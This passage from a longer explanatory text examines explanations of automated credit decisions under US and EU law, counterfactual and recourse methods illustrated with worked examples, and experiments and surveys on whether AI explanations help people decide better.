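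The notice can still be very brief. According to the official commentary of the CFPB (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), the regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the commentary's example: a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads this can check whether the lender has the right date, but does not learn how long would have been enough.

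The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex models. Lenders could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model was no defence. According to a footnote, post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for some models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist if those were not the actual reasons.

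The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons for the whole list. It now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants the true main reasons for a refusal, whatever model they use. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cullen and Dykman, lists three subjects of the amendment, and the notices that give these reasons are not among them. Applicants have lost a clear official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, and a regulator keen to enforce it. The National Consumer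 Law Center (NCLC (2025)) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

### European law asks for meaningful information

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made by computer without human involvement. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that D&B had not given her this information. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that D&B had already told her enough, so she went to court again.

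The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her that D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The court then asked the European Union's highest court what the law required.

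In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made, mainly so that they can give their view and contest it. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data the firm used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their personal data would have changed the result.

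D&B had argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a firm making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. They also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. CK had won a major point of law, but the judgment came more than five years after the federal court first ruled in her favour.

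A second European right covers some decisions in which a person also takes part. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other European law does not already provide such a right.

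Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already use the right it grants. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act a few days before that date, postponed many rules on high-risk systems, and for credit scoring these will apply from 2 December 2027. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delayed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Under another amended provision, systems introduced before the delayed rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so some of today's credit scores may stay outside the Act for years.

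### The smallest change that would have been enough

The judges' suggestion resembles a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. To find the smallest one, a program looks for the altered data x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

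Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model, y is the score needed, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to reaching the score.

Suppose a lender uses this invented rule, with amounts in thousands, and accepts anyone who scores at least 7:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 16 − 12 = 4, which is 3 points short. The table shows three ways to make up the difference. The third column is the sum of the changes. The last column is the sum after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants, here 20 for income and 10 for debt.

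| Change | New score | Size of change | Size after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 7.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.375 |
| Debt down 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Income up 3 and debt down 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.45 |

All three answers are correct, and there are infinitely many others. The smallest change is to repay debt if the distance is unscaled, and to earn more if it is scaled. Wachter and colleagues recommended a scaled distance because otherwise the result depends on the units. Neither distance measures how hard the change would be for this applicant.

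The suggestion also depends on λ. With λ = 10 and unscaled distances, the program's suggested repayment would be 4.86 thousand, for a score of 6.92. This is slightly below the pass mark, because repaying slightly less reduces the distance by more than it adds to the penalty. The program has to raise λ until the score is close enough to the pass mark, or treat the pass mark as a strict condition.

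Recourse limits the search to changes a person can make, which rules out becoming younger or erasing a past default. The program looks for the action that reaches the pass mark with the least effort. If our applicant can repay at most 4 thousand of debt, that adds 2.4 of the 3 missing points, and the applicant would also need to earn 1.5 thousand more to get the remaining 0.6.

Recourse might have helped CK very little. The court's expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind a score like hers. If her score depended mainly on these, the only practical way to improve it would have been to change her address. She would then have had better reason to contest the use of such data than to ask how to improve her score.

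Even changes that an applicant can make may have side effects. Suppose our applicant finds a job that pays 7.5 thousand more but has to borrow 3 thousand for a car to get there. The extra income adds 3 points and the new debt removes 1.8, so the score is 5.2 and the lender refuses again. With the car loan, the applicant would need to earn 12 thousand more instead of 7.5 thousand. A program can allow for this only if it has information on how one change causes another, which the scoring model does not provide.

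### The main reasons can point elsewhere

Unlike a counterfactual, a list of main reasons identifies the factors that hurt an applicant most. To find them, a lender has to compare the applicant with others, and the official commentary on Regulation B allows comparisons with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The table uses invented averages for both groups and shows how many points each input adds or subtracts.

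| | Our applicant | Average of all applicants | Points compared with all | Average of those who just passed | Points compared with those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | −8 | 40 | 0 |
| Debt | 20 | 25 | +3 | 15 | −3 |
| Score | 4 | 9 | −5 | 7 | −3 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, income is the only reason for the refusal, and debt counts in the applicant's favour. These points are also the Shapley values for this score, with all applicants as the reference group. A letter based on them would list income as the reason, although repaying 5 thousand of debt would be enough to get the loan. When the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed, debt is the only reason. Two lenders with identical models but different comparison groups could therefore send the same person accurate letters that have no reason in common.

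For a complex model, the lender must also choose an attribution method, and Krishna and colleagues found that common methods often rank inputs differently. A counterfactual avoids this problem because anyone with access to the model can easily check it by entering the changed data and seeing whether the decision changes. However, it describes only one way to get the loan approved and may leave out the factor that counted most against the applicant.

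### When the advice goes out of date

The smallest sufficient change takes the applicant exactly to the pass mark, so a slight change in the model can put them below it again. Suppose the applicant spends a year repaying 5 thousand. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 0.4 to 0.38. The applicant now scores 15.2 − 9 = 6.2 and is refused again, despite doing everything the letter suggested.

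If the lender had aimed for a score of 8 under the old model, the applicant would have had to repay about 6.7 thousand and would score 7.2 under the new one. A safety margin therefore costs the applicant money, and no margin protects against every future model. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would bear the risk if the economy or its finances changed.

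Lenders reasonably worry that explanations will reveal their models. Our example has two inputs and a straight-line rule, so the first two suggestions are enough to reconstruct the whole boundary between acceptance and refusal. A similar rule with ten inputs would take ten suggestions. Curved boundaries are harder to copy, but a competitor could still try by collecting many refusal letters.

Applicants might also improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Someone could pay off a bank loan by borrowing from a relative, and the lender would see less debt even though the person owed just as much. This argument for secrecy is weaker if the input itself affects repayment. A person who uses savings to repay 5,000 of debt has lower monthly bills, so the lender gains from telling applicants that debt lowers their scores. The argument is stronger for inputs that are only correlated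 with repayment, such as how long someone has lived in one place, but applicants have good reason to question the use of those inputs.

### Credit models that lenders can read

Many lenders already use logistic regression, a model whose weights they can read. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that it is still the dominant way to estimate the chance of default. But 54% of European banks were using AI to assess credit by November 2024. The paper cites estimates that machine learning could reduce the capital regulators require banks to hold by 12.4% to 17%, which gives banks a large financial incentive to use it.

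Researchers tried to keep the accuracy of a complex model while meeting regulators' demands for transparency. Using records from the American lending platform Lending Club, they trained XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, on all the available inputs. They then ranked the inputs by their SHAP values and trained simpler models on the top ones. With only 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer than the full XGBoost model used, the simpler models performed about as well.

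One of the simpler models was the explainable boosting machine, the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The other, penalised logistic tree regression, first grows decision trees with one or two splits and turns them into yes-or-no facts. One fact might be whether debt exceeds 15 thousand, and another whether debt is below that and income is above 30 thousand. A logistic regression then gives each original input and each new fact a weight, with a penalty that discourages large weights. The user can read the weights, though several of them may involve the same input.

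Using SHAP this way is safer than using it to write a refusal letter. If the ranking leaves out an important input, the simpler model will predict less accurately and the researchers can notice. There is no similar check for a misleading reason in a letter. However, the result comes from one dataset, and XGBoost is no longer the strongest model for comparison, since pretrained models lead recent benchmarks for tabular data. For a large lender, even a small loss of accuracy could be expensive.

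Loan records also do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid, just as the pneumonia records did not show how patients whom doctors always admitted would have fared at home. A model can therefore score well on past loans and still be wrong about the kinds of people whom earlier rules excluded, and reading its curves will not reveal whether they would have repaid.

An additive model makes it easy to calculate what would change a decision, but its jagged curves can produce strange advice. If the income curve dips between 50 and 52 thousand, someone earning 51 thousand could qualify by earning less. Lenders can prevent this by requiring that the score never falls as income rises, the kind of common-sense rule Maya Gupta described at the Barcelona workshop.

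### What the law needs from the methods

Research methods come closest to meeting the legal duty when a lender uses a readable model with few inputs. The lender can then take the reasons directly from the calculation, as American law requires, without having to validate an approximation. For a complex model, a counterfactual can provide the short, intelligible answer that the European judges suggested. A lender could send one letter that names the factors that counted most and a realistic change that would have got the loan approved. American law requires only the factors, and the European ruling leaves national courts to decide whether the counterfactual is sufficient.

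Applicants need more than a list of reasons or a counterfactual to contest a decision. A list that accurately reports the reasons for a refusal can still include a debt that the applicant repaid years ago, and a counterfactual calculated from that wrong figure will include repaying it again. Explanation methods also can't establish whether a lender should be using someone's address at all. American applicants can use the stated reasons to spot errors, and Europeans have a separate right under the GDPR to see their data and have mistakes corrected.

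CK's most basic problem was that the explanation D&B gave her did not match the decision. The European judges said D&B must explain the difference if the Viennese court confirms it. CK could not have detected the mismatch from the letter alone, because she had no access to the scoring system. An authority or court-appointed expert with that access could run the system on her data, compare the result with what D&B had told her, then change one input at a time to test D&B's stated reasons.

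## Do explanations help people? Experiments and surveys

An applicant may misread an accurate explanation of a refusal or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers can find out how often this happens only by giving people explanations and measuring what they do next. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

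### Guessing the price of an apartment

People saw eight facts about each apartment on the Upper West Side of New York, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a linear model predicted the price. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups had a model that used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and two had a model that used all eight facts. In each pair, one group could see the model's weights and the other saw only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. For ordinary apartments, both models made the same predictions after rounding, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

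After practising on ten apartments, people judged twelve more. They first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then estimated the price themselves.

As expected, people were best at guessing the predictions of the two-input model with visible weights. They could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed the eight-input model with hidden weights. People would have been more accurate if they had copied the model, because its estimates were better on average than their own.

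The experiment used its last two apartments to test whether people could catch a model's mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models did not account for this odd combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the models' weights corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with a model. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices one-tenth as high, closely replicated these results.

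In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert made no difference either. This time, however, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes as well as everyone else did.

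Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. To test this, they warned some of the 800 people in the fourth experiment whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. As before, people who saw the weights without a warning corrected the model's mistakes less than those who did not see the weights, but there was no significant difference among people who were warned. Designers may be able to avoid this harm by flagging unusual cases or by asking for the user's own judgement first.

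The participants were lay people recruited online, and experts might use the weights better. The weights helped the researchers, who could tell from the large weight on bathrooms which apartments the model would overprice. But the researchers had time to study the model as a whole, as Caruana's team did with the pneumonia graphs, while the participants had to price one apartment after another.

### When the model gives wrong advice

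Many earlier experiments had found that people decide better when a model explains its advice, but in those experiments the model alone was more accurate than people were with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people judged 51% of the reviews correctly without help and 75% with a model that explained its answers, while the model alone judged 87% correctly. When the model is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model more often.

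*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used problems on which the model was about as accurate as a person. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw the model's answer and its confidence, and most of these also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews, chosen either by LIME or by one of the researchers, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

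On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

The average combines two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, people with explanations did slightly better when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its errors there were easy to spot.

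Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce blind agreement by also giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve, since a person who distrusts the model still has to find the right answer. A satisfaction survey would still have favored this version. For the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it with highlights chosen by a researcher said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence.

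### Data scientists and their tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is a study of how critically data scientists read explanations. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had graphs of an additive model, similar to Caruana's pneumonia model, and five had SHAP charts for a model made of boosted trees. The researchers had put common faults into the data, and asked questions designed to reveal these and other problems.

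| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some people's ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same information on education included twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names for one type of employer | 1 of 11 |

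Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. This fault resembles the one that Chang and colleagues found in the blood oxygenation records. One participant noticed the jump but accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The additive model's graphs can expose faults like this, but apparently only to a reader who is already suspicious.

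The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. The second group had less confidence that the model was reasonable, yet they rated it just as ready for use. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions about the data or the model.

The survey also found that people given the additive model's graphs answered more questions about them correctly than people given SHAP charts did about theirs, and reported less mental effort. Caruana is one of the paper's authors, but the researchers registered this comparison before analysing the data, which left them less room to select favourable results.

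### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose from a fixed set of answers, so their accuracy could be compared. People who received a model's predictions with explanations outperformed people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the predictions. In the comparison that isolated the effect of explanations, which covered 7,706 participants, people who saw both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw predictions alone, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.16.

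People's accuracy on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations there would be less than half a percentage point.

Even this figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises if, for example, the researchers do not explain how they assigned people to groups, or if they drop some participants afterwards. High-risk studies showed a gain of 0.28, while low-risk studies showed a gain of 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals all had small average effects.

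These averages cover only some uses of explanations. Haag left out tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating prices, and studies in which people saw explanations after a task to help them do the next one better.

### Checking and learning

A few experiments have found much larger gains. Senoner and colleagues, whose heat maps helped radiologists, also tested manufacturing experts. The experts' median error rate was five times lower with heat maps than with unexplained predictions. In both settings, an expert can look at the highlighted spot and see whether anything is wrong with it. Explanations did not help people answer logic questions, perhaps because checking an argument takes about as much work as answering the question.

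People may also benefit more when they can learn from their results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The combination did relatively better in studies that told people after each case whether they had been right, and it tended to outperform the better of the two when people also received explanations. But studies that give feedback may differ from the others in many ways. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and explanations still provided no additional benefit.

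Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Schut and colleagues searched the network's internal activity for directions that represent concepts, found some that were new to human players, and showed that grandmasters could learn them. This is closer to scientific inference than to auditing a model, since the players wanted to learn about chess rather than about the program. Grandmasters were also unusually well placed to benefit, because they can test an unfamiliar idea by playing it out on a board.

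### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explanations report no experiment like these. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned testing with people in their title or abstract. The researchers read these and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported testing their method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

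Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts as participants. Many tests relied on asking people whether they found the method explainable, or on comparing it with an obviously worse explanation.

*Position*, the 2026 paper whose survey of researchers and practitioners was discussed earlier, gives a much higher figure. It used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a user study. More than half reported testing faithfulness.

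Part of the gap between 0.7% and 11% comes from the search terms. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". They counted papers without a match as having no human study, without reading them. The search did not cover the common phrase "user study". It would have missed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with 1,626 people, because the abstract mentions "user studies" but contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have a human study.

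The two groups of papers also differ. The Scopus search matches any paper with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in its abstract, so it can include a medical or engineering study that only applies SHAP to its own model. The 617 conference papers all had explainability as their main subject. Neither figure describes the whole field. *Position* leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common and where Bansal's and Kaur's teams published.

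For machine learning research, 11% is probably the better estimate, but it relies on a language model's answers to questions about the papers. When the authors answered 25 of the questions themselves, their answers matched the model's on 88%. This check was too small to show how accurate the model was on user studies in particular. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from top conferences and found that one in five had tested their methods with users. In each of the three counts, most papers included no test with users.

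### What people who use the methods report

The 34 people in *Position*'s survey were more positive about explanations than the experiments would suggest. Fifteen (44.1%) said explanations had helped significantly with their project, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Yet 15 of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The published totals do not show how much these groups overlap.

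Both answers can be true. A developer who uses an explanation to look for a bug can confirm the bug by other means, as the hospital researchers did after SHAP led them to the anaesthesia records. But the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed were also confident, even though they missed most of the planted faults, so a user's feeling that an explanation helped is weak evidence that it did.

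Feature attribution was by far the most popular approach. Twenty-four of the 34 people (70.6%) had used it, and between them they named 16 methods. Eighteen of the 34 had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because the results matched what they expected.

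The sample is too small and too unusual to support precise percentages. Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample, the true share behind a figure of 44.1% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. They were not, because people who had found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer. Most were also academics, and only six came from industry. The authors left out nine other respondents who had used only interpretable models. Seven of them reported significant help, which is a higher share, but nine people are too few for a comparison.

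### Should foundations come first?

*Position* concludes that researchers have been working in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it works. Its authors include Wortman Vaughan, who worked on both the apartment experiments and the study of data scientists, and Rudin. They want reviewers to check whether a paper defines its goal precisely, whether an experiment could prove its claims wrong, whether it tests faithfulness, whether its method has a concrete use, and whether the intended users have tried the method.

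*Position* also proposes a way to reduce the number of trials needed with people. Researchers often score explanations automatically, for example by how short or stable they are, and assume that a better score means a more useful explanation. It recommends testing this assumption for each task. If trials showed that doctors catch more errors when explanations are shorter, researchers could use length to screen new methods for that task and run further trials only on the best ones. The initial trials would supply the evidence that Doshi-Velez and Kim said tests without people depend on.

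*Position* answers several objections. One is that today's methods are too flawed to be worth building a theory on. The authors reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick experiments with new methods bring useful results sooner. The authors agree but expect sound principles to save more effort in the long run.

A third objection is that deep learning succeeded for years before anyone had a good theory of it, so explanation methods might also succeed without one. The authors reply that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, which research on explanations lacks.

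This reply is a better argument for measurement than for definitions. Shapley values have had an exact definition since 1953, but data scientists still misread charts based on them. Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improved people's decisions without needing a general theory of explanation. Definitions do help when methods disagree, because deciding whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data can rule out some of the 16 attribution methods in the survey.

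### Judging research by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues would judge the usefulness of interpretability work by how precisely it specifies an action someone could take and how good the evidence is that the action works. A method for correcting a particular fact inside a model, with tests showing that the correction works, scores high on both criteria, while a paper that says only that its findings "could inform safety research" scores low. They also want methods compared with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, as in AxBench, and not only with other interpretability methods.

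Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of applied work partly on incentives. Conferences don't require papers on new methods to include an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. They cite a study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas and seldom as the reason for changing a model or its training.

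Explanations can change what people do without improving the results. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations led people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Orgad and colleagues' second scale deals with this problem only if reviewers insist on evidence of better results. Such evidence usually requires a comparison group, since an action counts only if people would not have taken it anyway.

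Researchers also disagree about which actions should count. Some think interpretability should serve only AI safety, and worry that findings that improve models' performance could also make them more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues count gains in both safety and performance.

David Bau defended curiosity-driven research in a 2025 essay, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary, and some of their own examples support Bau because they would have scored poorly for usefulness when they first appeared but influenced later work. In 2021, Geva and colleagues showed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory in which information can be looked up. They proposed no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to build methods for editing what a model has stored. The discovery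 of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it learn from examples in its prompt, later influenced the design of a new type of model called Mamba.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to track usefulness over time, not demand it from every paper. That is reasonable, but it does little to help a funder choose between two exploratory projects today. It is more useful for deciding when to stop. If many researchers have pursued a line of work for several years and nobody outside it has changed what they do because of it, curiosity alone is a poor reason to keep giving it a large share of the money.
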